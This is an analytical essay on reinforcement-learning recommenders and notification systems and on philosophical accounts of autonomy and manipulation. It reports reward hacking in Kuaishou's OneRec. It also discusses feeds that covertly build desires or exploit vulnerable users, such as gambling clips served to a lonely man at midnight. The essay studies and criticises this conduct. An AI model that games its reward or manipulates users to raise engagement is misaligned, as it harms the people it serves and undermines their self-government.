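# How reinforcement-learning personalization can reduce personal autonomy

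## How reinforcement-learning personalization works

Personalization means adapting what a digital service shows or says, and when, to the individual user. For example, a service may choose which posts come first in a feed, which advertisement appears beside them, and when to send a phone notification. Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Since 2018, engineers at Facebook, YouTube, Twitter, LinkedIn and the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou have published accounts of using RL to personalize parts of their services.

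Greene, Shmueli and Ray (2023), in *Taking the Person Seriously*, described the aim of reinforcement-learning personalization as "the adaptive control of human user environments" and argued that it can reduce personal autonomy, a person's capacity to govern their life by values and reasons they can recognize as their own. A user environment is everything a service can vary in what it presents to a user, including items, order, wording, timing and defaults. How much of the argument holds depends partly on engineering details, especially what number the software maximizes and how far into the future that number extends.

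### Learning when to send a notification

Suppose an app can send each user one notification a day, in the morning, at lunchtime or in the evening. One user opens 4% of the morning notifications, 6% of the lunchtime ones and 9% of the evening ones. Nobody knows these rates at the start, so the software has to estimate them from which notifications the user opens.

The software repeats the same loop every day. It reads the state, which is a description of the user and the situation, such as the weekday and whether the user opened the last few notifications. It then selects an action, here one of the three sending times, and converts the user's response into a numerical reward, which is 1 for an open and 0 for anything else. The rule that picks an action for each state is the policy. The software learns by adjusting the policy so that actions that have earned high rewards become more frequent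 in similar states. The loop runs on implicit feedback, which is behaviour that the app records without asking the user anything, such as opens, pauses and scrolling.

Good estimates need some deliberate variety. If the software tried each hour 20 times and then stuck with the best record, there would be a 15% chance (0.91 to the power of 20) that the evening notifications had drawn no opens at all, and the software would probably drop the best hour for good. The usual remedy is exploration, which means sometimes choosing an action that does not look best in order to learn more about it. In the simplest scheme, known as ε-greedy, the software picks the best-looking action most of the time and a random one otherwise. With 10% exploration, and once the estimates have settled, the expected open rate is

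0.9 × 9% + 0.1 × (4% + 6% + 9%) / 3 ≈ 8.7%.

Random sending would give 6.3% and perfect knowledge 9%. The system falls 0.3 points short of perfect knowledge because it runs a small experiment on the user one day in ten. The operator accepts this loss so that the system keeps learning as people change. A user who starts working nights, for example, will soon have a different best hour.

Facebook's engineers described a working loop of this kind in *Horizon* (2018). The software could either send a candidate notification or drop it. The reward counted the user's interactions and activity on Facebook, minus a penalty for each notification sent, which kept the volume down. The software estimated the long-term value of each action and sent the notification if the estimate for sending was much higher. The engineers reported a significant improvement in activity after this policy replaced an older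 prediction system for certain types of notification.

### Bandits and Markov decision processes

The sending-time example assumes that Tuesday's notification has no effect on how the user behaves on Wednesday. Computer scientists call this kind of problem a bandit, after the slot machine, because the player faces the same machine after every pull. A contextual bandit adds a state, so the best hour can differ between weekdays and weekends, but the software still scores each choice separately. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov et al., 2026) explains that this approach assumes the context does not depend on earlier actions.

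A Markov decision process (MDP) drops that assumption. To the states, actions and rewards it adds a transition function, which gives the probability of each possible next state after a given action in the current one. The software then looks for the policy with the highest expected cumulative reward:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

Here π is the policy, r₀ the reward that follows the present action, r₁ the reward that follows the next one, and E the average over all sequences of events the policy could produce. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, and setting it to 0 gives the bandit's one-step score. Matveev and colleagues set γ to 0.9 for a music feed, so a like ten tracks from now counted about 35% as much as a like now. Their reward was 1 for a like plus a tenth of the fraction of the track the user played.

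The horizon is the number of future steps of reward that a system counts, and a small change in it can reverse the system's policy even when the user and the reward stay the same. Suppose a user opens 9% of notifications when rested and 3% when tired. Any notification leaves the user tired the next day, and a day without one restores them. With a one-day horizon, sending always beats not sending, because even a tired user might open the notification. With a two-day horizon, sending daily is still best for users who start rested, with 12 expected opens per hundred users against 9 for sending on only one day. With a three-day horizon, sending daily yields 15, while sending on the first and third days yields 18.

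*Should I send this notification?* (O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Twitter, explains that a short-sighted system will always send a notification because the annoyance comes later. Twitter's long-horizon version sent fewer notifications than the existing system, had a higher open rate and produced the same level of engagement. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (2022), from LinkedIn, raises the similar concern that a notification's effects within a few hours and its effects over a week or longer may point in opposite directions. A long horizon is therefore not in itself a threat to autonomy, since at Twitter it spared people some interruptions.

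The long-horizon policy did better because its objective accounted for fatigue, which is a change in the user. The same kind of objective can also reward changing a user's interests. For example, a feed might show a user three introductory videos on a topic the user hardly watches, because some users who sit through them go on to watch fifty more. A bandit cannot select the first video for that reason, because its score for that video excludes the later viewing. It may still change the user's interests through repetition, but its scores don't include the value of causing that change. In an MDP, the later viewing counts towards the first video's value, so the software can learn a sequence of recommendations that builds an interest, even if the early ones earn little reward. To learn this, it needs data in which such sequences occur and a state that carries some trace of the developing interest.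 This does not settle whether training favours changing users' interests over catering to the ones they already have.

That trace records the user's behaviour. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) describes a state that could hold a user's clicks in each topic over the last hour, six hours and day. In the paper's example, two students click on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. The software has the same state for both, even though Alice is more likely to read the next article, which is about federal politics. A policy that plans over such states does not account for people's reasons for clicking.

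### From asking people to controlling their environment

Greene and colleagues describe RL as the latest stage in the history of personalization. Early systems encoded expert knowledge, and later ones asked people what they liked through ratings and surveys. As technology companies adopted advertising as a business model, they began recording clicks, scrolls and dwell time, the seconds a user spends on an item. With RL, the software also changes what a user sees, measures the response and changes it again. Their timeline labels the stages with phrases such as "Ask the person", "Surveil the user" and "Control the person". The last stage, "Blackbox control the person", refers to the arrival of deep neural networks, whose workings even experts may be unable to explain.

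Control here has its engineering meaning, as when a thermostat controls a room by comparing the temperature with a target and switching the heating on or off. In RL personalization, on this account, the software is the controller and its users are the controlled system. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts economists, who put much of their effort into inferring preferences and constraints from data, with the "control culture" of RL, whose engineers typically take the objective as given and ask how to compute and deploy the best policy. If the objective is wrong about what people care about, nothing in the control loop will correct it.

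The argument moves from controlling "user environments" to the stronger claim that the system can "control the person". Shopkeepers arrange their shelves, but customers still choose what to buy, and the user in the notification example still decides whether to open the message. The stronger claim needs evidence about how people respond, which the engineering formalism cannot provide.

Greene and colleagues identify five features of RL personalization that they think endanger people and societies. One is its speed, interactivity and automatic adaptation. They cite an advertising system that adjusts the gaze of a model's face in real time to influence where users look and click, and they worry that such systems adapt faster than people can reflect. Another is the volume of behavioural data. RL needs many more interactions than older methods did because most combinations of state and action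 produce no reward and successive observations of the same user are similar. Engineers can also train new policies on old interactions, which gives companies a reason to keep all their interaction data.

Because exploration involves chance, an operator cannot say beforehand exactly what the software will do to each user or what data it will collect as a result. This is hard to reconcile with data protection rules that require a stated purpose. Chance also spreads the burden of exploration unevenly. With 10% exploration, about ten users in every million would receive exploratory actions on every day of a given five-day period.

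The remaining two features concern effects on people. Greene and colleagues call one nonconsensual behaviour modification. Therapists who try to change behaviour need the patient's consent, and academic experimenters usually need an ethics board's approval as well, but a platform can run automated experiments on its users without review by an independent board. People also cannot meaningfully consent to forming a habit they do not notice. The other feature is harmful behaviour by the software when it optimizes a business metric. Designers reward clicks because clicks usually go with revenue or satisfaction, but a powerful optimizer may find ways to raise clicks without improving either.

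Adaptivity, heavy data use and unpredictability follow more or less directly from how the reinforcement-learning loop works. Behaviour modification and harmful optimization are predictions, and how seriously to take them depends on which systems companies actually use.

### What platforms have deployed

The clearest public cases of long-horizon RL in use are notification systems. Besides the Twitter and LinkedIn work, Liu, Liang and colleagues at Facebook reported in *Reinforcement Learning-based Product Delivery Frequency Control* (2020) that they had used deep RL to control how often notifications go out, in several applications at a scale of billions of users. Engineers have also tested long-horizon RL on several feeds, but the best-documented large feed trained with RL has a one-step horizon, and in 2025 the usual method was still to predict the user's next response.

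*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a recommender then in production at YouTube. REINFORCE is an algorithm that makes an action more probable in proportion to the reward that followed it. The engineers added up reward over 4 to 10 hours, so the software could credit a video with what the user watched later that day. The recommender was one of many programs that nominated candidate videos, and a separate ranking model scored the nominations before users saw any.

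Much of the paper deals with a problem that the notification example doesn't show. YouTube's software learned from logs, which contained responses only to videos that earlier recommenders had chosen. Chen and colleagues illustrated the problem with ten items worth 1 to 10 points and an old policy that favoured the worst ones. Without correction, the new policy recommends each item in proportion to its reward times its past frequency, so by their formula the best item gets under 5% of recommendations. Their correction weights each logged action by how probable it is under the new policy relative to the old one, and in the simulation the new policy then recommends the best item most often.

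The live effects were modest. The engineers judged ε-greedy exploration unworkable at YouTube because random picks from millions of videos would most likely include inappropriate ones. Instead, they drew at random from videos the policy already scored highly. Adding the resulting data to the training raised watch time by 0.07%. The correction for logged data did not significantly change watch time, although people viewed 0.53% more videos. A further correction, which accounted for YouTube showing many videos at once, raised watch time by 0.85%. Each figure compares successive versions of the component, so none measures what RL gained over a recommender without it.

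RL did not then become standard across the industry. *RecoMind* (2025), by Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues at Pinterest, describes typical recommenders as greedy one-step models, which score each item by the probability of an immediate response, such as a click, and show the items with the highest scores. The engineers wrote that RL "remains scarce" in very large recommenders because exploring hundreds of millions of items is hard and rebuilding a working system is costly and risky. This is hard to reconcile with Greene and colleagues (2023), who stated that Facebook, Instagram, Spotify, Amazon, Pinterest and TikTok employ RL, citing two conference papers on recommendation algorithms. The accounts probably differ partly because Greene and colleagues count bandits as RL, and a company "employs" RL if one component uses it. The Pinterest engineers are the better source on how large feeds mostly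 work.

Among publicly described systems, Kuaishou's goes furthest. The company's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a single model that generates recommendations directly, replacing the usual series of programs that nominate and rank videos. The model's inputs include the user's age, gender and viewing history of up to 100,000 videos, with playing time, likes, comments and follows. The model first learns to predict which videos users will watch, much as a language model learns to predict words. In the RL stage, it generates 512 candidate videos for a sampled user, and a second network, trained on viewing and interaction records, scores each one. The model is then adjusted to make videos that scored above the group's average more probable and the rest less so.

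OneRec calculates each video's reward separately, without including any later state or summing over future viewing. Its RL therefore has a one-step horizon, like a bandit algorithm. Matveev and colleagues likewise argue that systems such as OneRec learn to agree with a reward model instead of optimizing long-term reward.

In a one-week test on 5% of traffic, OneRec with an extra selection step raised the time people spent in Kuaishou's main app by 0.54% and in its Lite version by 1.24%. The company then extended it to about a quarter of requests. RL accounts for only part of this gain. When the engineers compared the model with and without RL on their combined preference score, time in the two apps differed by 0.26% and 0.22%. The choice of reward mattered a good deal. In one trial, the engineers rewarded predicted viewing alone. Compared with the old system, watch time was 1.62% higher without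 RL and 3.17% higher with it, while the number of videos viewed was 4.18% lower without RL and 9.87% lower with it. The engineers noted that longer viewing need not mean better recommendations. They also admitted to "slight reward hacking" (software raising its score without the intended improvement) and called the design of their reward system "very rudimentary".

Later papers show that the system is still changing. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) reports more engagement on feeds with 400 million daily users, but also drops of 44.7% and 36.7% in views of newly posted videos. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) reports that by July 2026 a model from this family supplied 57% of what users saw on Kwai Brazil, one of the company's overseas services, though separate ranking stages still ordered its recommendations.

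Long-horizon RL has reached feeds mainly through live tests. Ben Ayed and colleagues trained a policy on whole sessions, using an existing one-step model to simulate users' responses, then tested it on a video streaming platform. People watched 15.81% more videos for over ten seconds, and the depth of sessions with at least ten interactions rose by 4.71%. Matveev and colleagues also optimized whole sessions, but only on recorded data. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025), another Kuaishou study, reports the largest experiment. The company based the reward on the lasting relationship between a viewer and a streamer, with the aim of increasing revenue. From July to October 2024, the policy served over 20 million users of Kwai's live-streaming feed, and total revenue rose by 38.64%. Kuaishou then tested it on a fifth of the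 users of its short-video feed.

Google has taken an intermediate approach, rewarding near-term behaviour that stands in for a long-term goal. According to a summary on Google Research's page for Minmin Chen, the first author of the YouTube paper, researchers searched logs for patterns of behaviour that predict more frequent visits five months later. They then used those patterns as rewards in an RL recommender on a platform with billions of users. The software therefore does not need to plan five months ahead.

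Public sources do not establish whether TikTok, Instagram or YouTube currently rank their feeds with RL or, if so, over what time horizon. Fortune (2026) reported that YouTube had brought in modelling experts from Google DeepMind to improve recommendations on Shorts, its short-video service, but they could do this with RL or with prediction alone. A QCon SF conference page lists a talk by a Meta engineer on RL for user retention, which is evidence of interest in RL but little more. Even Kuaishou's disclosures are incomplete. *DIRECTOR* (2026), a paper on the reordering stage of Kuaishou's main feed, omits the full design of the existing production system "due to confidentiality".

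Knowing which algorithm a company uses doesn't fully reveal how far ahead the company is optimizing. Greene and colleagues cite press reporting that TikTok optimizes for time spent and user retention, and a company can pursue both with a one-step predictor. Its engineers can run two versions side by side for a week or a month and keep the one that brings more people back. Kuaishou judged OneRec partly by a seven-day measure of this kind. By choosing versions this way, engineers optimize over a much longer period, even if the software only considers the next video.

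## What autonomy requires, and when influence becomes manipulation

Philosophers mostly agree that an autonomous person governs their own life, but they disagree about what self-government requires. The same feed can therefore reduce someone's autonomy on one account but not on another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) sorts the usual requirements into competency conditions, such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity conditions, which concern whether a person's desires are in some sense their own. Most adults are autonomous by any plausible standard, but a person can lack autonomy in one area, as a smoker who cannot quit may be autonomous about everything except cigarettes. Critics of personalization therefore need only show that a service makes people noticeably less self-governing in one part of life, such as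 how they spend their evenings.

### Endorsing one's own desires

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account starts from the observation that people have desires about their desires. Teaching notes from Pomona College, drawing on Frankfurt's paper, define a first-order desire as a desire to do something, and a person's will as the first-order desire that moves them to act. A second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire be one's will. Frankfurt illustrates this with three drug addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug and wants not to act on the craving, but does so anyway. The willing addict is delighted with the craving. The "wanton" addict has never considered which desire ought to move them to act.

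Three people scrolling through videos at one in the morning can differ in how they regard what they are doing. One wants to sleep but keeps watching, one is enjoying the evening and approves of it, and one has never thought about it. For Frankfurt, the unwilling viewer acts under a force other than their own, while the willing viewer acts of their own free will even if they could not have stopped. Jongepier and Klenk use themselves as examples in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022). One of them installed screen-time warnings and cheerfully dismisses them. The other deleted email from their phone but keeps logging back in through the browser.

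To violate Frankfurt's condition, an adaptive system has to strengthen a desire until the user acts on it instead of the one they want to act on. It can do this without lying or hiding anything. It might also fill every pause in which people could ask themselves what they want, making them more like the wanton. The system may be unable to tell the three viewers apart, just as it could not distinguish the two students who clicked on the same articles for different reasons.

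A well-known problem with Frankfurt's test is that a service that can change what people want can presumably also change which wants they approve of. A second-order desire produced by manipulation seems no more authentic than any other manipulated desire, and checking it against a third-order desire raises the same problem. According to *Personal Autonomy* (Vice, 1999), Gerald Dworkin responded by requiring that people identify with their desires after critical reflection, and that outside influence has not made that identification alien to them. He called the second condition "procedural independence".

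An adaptive system would violate Dworkin's independence condition by interfering with a person's reflection. Suppose a heavy viewer begins to have doubts, and the feed then shows them a series of posts in which similar people explain why they stopped feeling guilty. If the viewer comes to accept their habit, their desires line up as Frankfurt requires. They are independent in Dworkin's sense if the posts gave them something to think about, but not if the posts wore down their ability to think about it. A definition of manipulation is one way to distinguish these cases.

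### A history one would accept

John Christman shifted the test of autonomy from the desire itself to how the desire developed. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his conditions in full. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if they did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had they attended to it. The lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

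Suppose a nurse has no interest in the stock market. Over a year, her feed shows her videos about day trading, mostly after bad shifts, when she watches them longest. She now trades every morning, is proud of it and wants to keep wanting it. On Frankfurt's account, she is autonomous because she endorses her desire to trade. On Christman's, it depends on how she would react to a log of the past year. The desire is hers if she wouldn't mind what she saw, but not if she would be appalled that the videos came when she was most miserable, however wholeheartedly she trades now. A system therefore violates Christman's condition only if it builds a desire through a process the user would have resisted if they had noticed it. The sequences of recommendations that long-horizon reinforcement learning can find may do this, because a user who sees one video at a time can't easily notice the sequence.

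The historical test has difficulties too. People can hate the way they acquired something and still be glad to have it, as many musicians feel about childhood practice. Someone might resent how a feed hooked them on chess but still consider chess the best thing in their life, and it seems harsh to call that love of chess alien to them. The test is also hypothetical, and its result depends on who does the imagining. After a year of trading videos, the nurse may have picked up a trader's attitude to sales tactics and find nothing wrong with the log, even if she would have objected to much of it a year ago. Christman's second condition is meant for such cases, but to apply it, someone has to judge whether her new outlook inhibits reflection or is merely different.

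### Options, standing and power

Joseph Raz held that autonomy depends on a person's circumstances as well as their mind. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, quote his "ruling idea" that "people should make their own lives". In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz held that this requires suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. One of his examples is a man trapped in a pit with enough food, who lacks adequate options because all his many choices are trivial, such as whether to eat now or later.

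A video feed with millions of clips may offer less meaningful choice than its size suggests, but its users can put the phone down and do something else. Raz's requirement of an adequate range of options matters more where a service controls access to important options, as a job site or a dating app does. Suppose a job site shows a woman only care work, because people with similar records click on it. She wants care work and endorses that desire, so she passes Frankfurt's test. On Raz's account, she still lacks an adequate range of options, even if she would have picked care work from a longer list. The system has violated her autonomy by leaving out other jobs, without changing any of her desires.

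Baumann (2008), in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, distinguishes two kinds of relational account. Causal accounts hold that relationships help autonomy develop and survive, while constitutive accounts hold that a person's social environment or standing is part of what autonomy is. On a causal account, an adaptive system reduces autonomy if it weakens the relationships or self-respect that people need to stick to their own plans. On a constitutive account, it reduces autonomy if it helps put someone in a subordinate position.

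The philosopher Thomas Hill describes a deferential wife who willingly subordinates her interests to her husband's. Suppose a feed encouraged her deference with years of posts about obedient wives, and she has calmly considered this history and does not mind it. She may well pass Christman's test, but on a constitutive account that requires equal standing, she isn't autonomous, because her husband makes the decisions. The drawback of this stricter view is that it ties autonomy to ways of life the theorist approves of, and a designer who adopted it would have to overrule some users about their own lives. The same problem arises in choosing an objective for people who have scaled back their preferences to fit their circumstances.

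Philip Pettit's theory in *Republicanism* (1997) is about freedom, but it captures a worry about platforms that the accounts of autonomy can miss. Pettit defined freedom as non-domination, where one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. A slave with a kindly master is unfree because the master could interfere at any time, even if he never does. A company that can reorder what a billion people see, without having to answer to them, has some power of this kind even if its software does nothing harmful.

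If a scrupulous company's users are all glad of what they see, they pass Frankfurt's test, but on Pettit's account the company still dominates them, at least to the extent that they cannot easily leave. Members of a cooperative who vote on how their feed works, but find it so gripping that they scroll against their own wishes, fail Frankfurt's test without being dominated in Pettit's sense. Pettit thought of interference as more or less intentional, so an unplanned side effect of training would not by itself count as domination, but the company's standing power to alter the feed would.

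### Three definitions and one feed

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgment. Philosophers dispute the exact definition, and a system that nobody designed to manipulate may count as manipulative under some definitions but not others.

Suppose a man who lives alone gets few messages after ten in the evening and often scrolls until two. The software behind his feed is rewarded for watch time, and its inputs include the hour, his recent clicks and how fast he scrolls. It has learned to show clips of slot-machine wins after midnight to people who behave as he does, because they watch the clips to the end. No engineer chose gambling or knows that the software does this. A few weeks later, the man opens an account with an online casino.

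The detection part is plausible. Susser and colleagues recount a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents. According to the report, the company could tell from online activity when young people felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements.

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision-making by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities. An influence is covert if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting their decision. This covertness separates manipulation from persuasion, which offers reasons openly, and from coercion, which openly removes options. The man sees the clips, but he doesn't know, and could hardly find out, that they come at this hour because people in his state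 keep watching. The influence is hidden and it exploits his loneliness. But nobody intends it, so by the letter of the definition he has not been manipulated.

Defining manipulation as hidden influence has another problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are familiar forms of manipulation and are hard to miss. An app that warns a user every evening that a 200-day streak is about to end is nagging openly. Susser and colleagues suspect that most such cases are failed attempts at covert influence. But it would be odd to say that a guilt trip stops being manipulative once its target recognizes it.

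*The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025) summarizes Robert Noggle's 1996 account, in which a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should respond to reasons, and emotions should fit the situation. The ideals that count are the ones the manipulator accepts, so a fanatic who spreads falsehoods he believes is mistaken but not manipulative. Nagging and guilt trips can be manipulative even when done openly. Describing starving children vividly, so that a listener feels as sad as the facts warrant, need not be.

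The gambling clips produce many faulty states of mind. The man sees hundreds of wins and almost no losses, so he probably overestimates his chances, and his wish to play depends more on his mood than on any reason. Even if he knows the odds, the clips may tempt him to act against his better judgment, which Noggle's later work also treats as a way to manipulate someone. Again, though, no one is trying to cause these effects.

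The two definitions give different results if the clips are swapped. Suppose a designer deliberately has the feed show lonely people true stories about joining a choir when they are most susceptible, without telling them why. If wanting to join is a fitting response to a viewer's situation, Noggle's account gives no reason to object. Susser and colleagues, however, hold that even benevolent manipulation toward a person's own goals does harm, because it leaves the person unable to understand their own decisions.

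Michael Klenk's definition, in *(Online) Manipulation* (2022), comes closest to fitting the original feed. Klenk says a manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something and is careless about whether the chosen method reveals reasons to them. The manipulator need not intend to hide anything or cause any fault. The company aims to keep people watching, and it chose to train the feed on watch time, which takes no account of whether a clip gives anyone a reason to watch. So the company manipulates the man into watching. It is less clear that it manipulates him into gambling, since nobody at the company aimed at that. The definition may also be too broad. A café owner who plays pleasant music so that customers linger is not revealing reasons either, and few people would call that manipulation.

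### Influence that nobody intends

Graff thinks the whole approach through manipulation is a mistake for cases like this one. The argument has four steps:

1. On standard accounts, manipulation requires a manipulative intention or attitude.
2. For much algorithmic curation, nobody can identify such an intention or attitude.
3. The curation can wrong people anyway.
4. An account of the wrong should therefore concentrate on the influence itself, and in particular on the risk it poses to users' autonomy.

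Graff supports the requirement of intention with a story about Alice, who scrolls through friends' party photos until she is dissatisfied with her own quiet evenings. An advertisement for concert tickets then appears, and she buys two. In a variation, her friend Brandon happens to message her just then and invites her to the concert. Her judgment is just as poor, but Brandon knows nothing about her mood, and it would be odd to accuse him of manipulating her. Poor reasoning in the target is therefore not enough to make influence manipulative. Something about the influencer must also matter, and philosophers have usually looked for it in the influencer's mind. Marcia Baron, for example, locates it in a general disposition to steer others too much or in the wrong ways, and allows that the intent may be subconscious.

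The intention could belong to the company, its individual employees or the algorithm. Many philosophers reduce group intentions to those of individuals, and inferring a company's intentions from its conduct means relying on statements that the company carefully controls. Thomas Nys and Bart Engelen cite Google's advice to app developers to consider several ways of making money as evidence of a guilty mind, but Graff replies that Google does not mention any particular kind of influence in that advice. Attributing the intention to individual employees is also difficult, because a harm can be foreseeable for an organization as a whole when no single employee could have foreseen it. Attributing it to the algorithm assumes that software can have intentions, which is too controversial to build a case on.

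Graff also considers a definition that does not require the manipulator to have a mind. Jessica Pepp and colleagues propose that a behaviour is manipulative only if its tendency to have a certain influence partly explains why it occurs. This definition correctly implies that Brandon did not manipulate Alice, since he would have sent the message whatever her mood. The advertisement can still count as manipulative, since it appears because such timing produces clicks. Graff objects that the definition would be hard to apply, because usually nobody can explain the output of a deep neural network.

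Graff instead proposes an "autonomy risk view". Online influence is wrong if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could refrain, unless something outweighs the wrong. Graff models this view on negligence. A housing company whose building collapses on its tenants has wronged them whatever it intended, and someone who exposes people to asbestos has wronged them before anyone falls ill. Graff does not mind whether people still call such influence manipulation.

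Graff uses two conditions for autonomy. People must be able to act for considerations that really count in favour of what they do, and their decisions must fit, often enough, with their commitments and plans. If Alice had decided to spend her free evenings learning French, the concert could be a perfectly good reason to go out but not her own, because it conflicts with that plan. A single concert hardly matters, but a feed that targets her insecurity every evening might gradually replace her plans with whatever is most tempting at the time. Graff expects this because curation software detects passing moods precisely and, unlike a considerate friend, exploits them whenever doing so is profitable.

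The weakest part of the argument is Graff's claim that it would be "very fortuitous" if the reasons a feed makes vivid matched a user's own projects. A person who is learning French probably watches French videos, and a feed trained on watch time will probably supply more of them. Commitments affect what people watch, as moods do. The software gives no weight to commitments as such, but how often it pulls people away from theirs is an empirical question. Graff leaves a fuller review of the evidence to later work and describes findings on self-esteem, one of the proposed routes of harm, as somewhat inconclusive. Until someone measures the risk, it is hard to say which feeds are dangerous and which are merely distracting.

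The claim that nobody has the relevant intention is also open to challenge. In the gambling case, the company intends to increase watch time but does not intend the particular means, so the dispute is over whether manipulation requires intending the means. On Klenk's account it does not, so a company can manipulate people through carelessness even if it has never heard of the midnight pattern. Graff's first step holds on the accounts of Noggle, Baron, and Susser and colleagues, but not on every account of manipulation.

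Knowingly letting software exploit someone is also little different from intending to exploit him. Suppose an analyst at the company notices the pattern and reports it, but the managers leave the software running because the numbers are good. From then on, they are knowingly using the man's loneliness, even if they never wanted to. If the company never checks for such patterns because the findings might be awkward, it seems negligent. Greenspan offers some support for judging the company as a whole, arguing that manipulation sets up unfair terms of social exchange and that moral philosophy should evaluate the acts of groups as well as individuals.

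The difficulty of explaining neural networks is also less damaging to Pepp and colleagues' view than Graff suggests. We can know that reward shaped a network's choices without interpreting the network, and Graff relies on this when explaining Alice's advertisement. It is harder to establish which influence earned the reward. Engineers could remove the inputs that track the hour and the man's recent messages, retrain the software and see whether the gambling clips still arrive at midnight. If they stop, his vulnerability was part of the explanation.

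In a related approach, Micah Carroll, Alan Chan, Henry Ashton and David Krueger's *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) defines a system as manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward in training. The words "as if" allow the definition to include intent without assuming that software has a mind. On a strict reading, software with a one-step horizon has no incentive to change the man in the gambling case, but it can still exploit the loneliness he already has.

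None of these definitions identifies who is to blame. In Jongepier and Klenk's collection, Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt treat manipulation through the pursuit of engagement as an emergent phenomenon, closer to collective action than to any one person's plan. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, argue that software can hinder autonomy but cannot literally disrespect anyone, because it is not a moral agent and has no duties. There are still norms about how such systems ought to be, and the people who design and use them have the corresponding duties. On this view, even without an intention to manipulate, somebody had a duty to build the gambling feed differently or to check what it was doing.

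### Friends, teachers and advertisers

Friends, teachers and advertisers also change what people want, often without saying so. A theory under which all such influence is wrong would be useless for criticizing feeds.

Susser and colleagues answer that people can usually notice everyday influences, understand them and allow for them. Someone who becomes interested in tents because a friend loves camping knows where the interest came from. This overstates how much people notice, since they also pick up accents, ambitions and prejudices from their surroundings without realizing it. Nys and Engelen similarly object that critics of online influence seem to assume that users would otherwise have acted autonomously. Graff replies that autonomy comes in degrees, so a feed can reduce users' autonomy even if they were never fully autonomous, and that creating a risk is wrong whether or not anyone can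 prove harm in a given case.

Some influence is unavoidable, but that doesn't excuse every use of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on manipulation gives the example of a man on a crowded subway car, where passengers are bound to bump into one another. He deliberately bumps a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes, and he can't defend this by saying that some bumping was inevitable. Similarly, every feed has to put something first, but that doesn't entitle a company to put first whatever works best on someone's weaknesses.

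Good friends differ mostly in being selective about when and how they influence someone. Graff illustrates this by developing one of Noggle's examples. A man has thought hard about charity and decided to give his limited money to nature conservation. An acquaintance knows this but works on his feelings about famine until he gives there instead. The acquaintance has done something questionable, even though famine relief is an excellent cause. A considerate friend would leave the decision alone or argue about it openly. Friends can also explain themselves and listen to a reply. A feed trained on watch time changes its recommendations only when a user's behaviour changes, so an objection the user never acts on has no effect.

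Teachers are a harder case, because they instil habits in children who are too young to judge the reasons for them. The usual defence is that good schooling leaves pupils better able to question what they were taught. A service could aim for the same result, but a reward for clicks or watch time does not favour it.

Personalized advertising differs from earlier advertising mainly in degree. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared the targets of advertising to people beset by demons that instil a passion for silk shirts or kitchenware. If a personalized advertisement that plays on loneliness is manipulative, then so was a 1958 billboard that did the same. Personalization adds timing and individual fit, and software can test thousands of variations, but the older debate is a reason for caution about assuming that this makes the influence much stronger. Michael Phillips reviewed a large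 body of evidence in 1997 and argued that critics had vastly overestimated advertising's power over consumers.

Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, argues that the comparison with friends partly favours the feed. The argument concerns two dimensions of authenticity, which overlaps with autonomy. "Volitional alignment" is Frankfurt's idea that people should act on desires they endorse. "Self-understanding" means knowing what those desires are, or knowing enough about oneself to form good ones. People have always relied on others for self-understanding. If a mother asks her son how he would feel about breaking bad news to patients several times a month, her question may help him more than introspection would in deciding whether to become an oncologist.

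Brown criticises recommenders on volitional alignment, arguing that they frustrate second-order desires by design because they rely on behavioural signals that correlate poorly with what people want to want. As evidence, Brown cites an experiment by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song in which participants could set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. Without being paid to do so, 78% set binding limits and kept them into the final weeks, and screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. This is good evidence that many people use their phones more than they would choose to in advance, but it doesn't separate the effect of recommendations from that of messages, games or boredom.

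Brown is more hopeful about self-understanding. The BBC journalist Ellie House described realizing that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify had recommended more and more series and playlists with lesbian and bisexual themes. Brown adds an invented case in which Hao, a married man who has long known that he is attracted to men, sees a good deal of LGBTQ+ content in his feed and begins to ask what this side of himself means to him. In both cases, the recommendations prompted a question that the person answered for themselves. The philosopher Casey Doyle objects that people stop making up their own minds when they let software tell them what they think or feel. Brown replies that this objection applies to pure deference, not to noticing a pattern and thinking about it.

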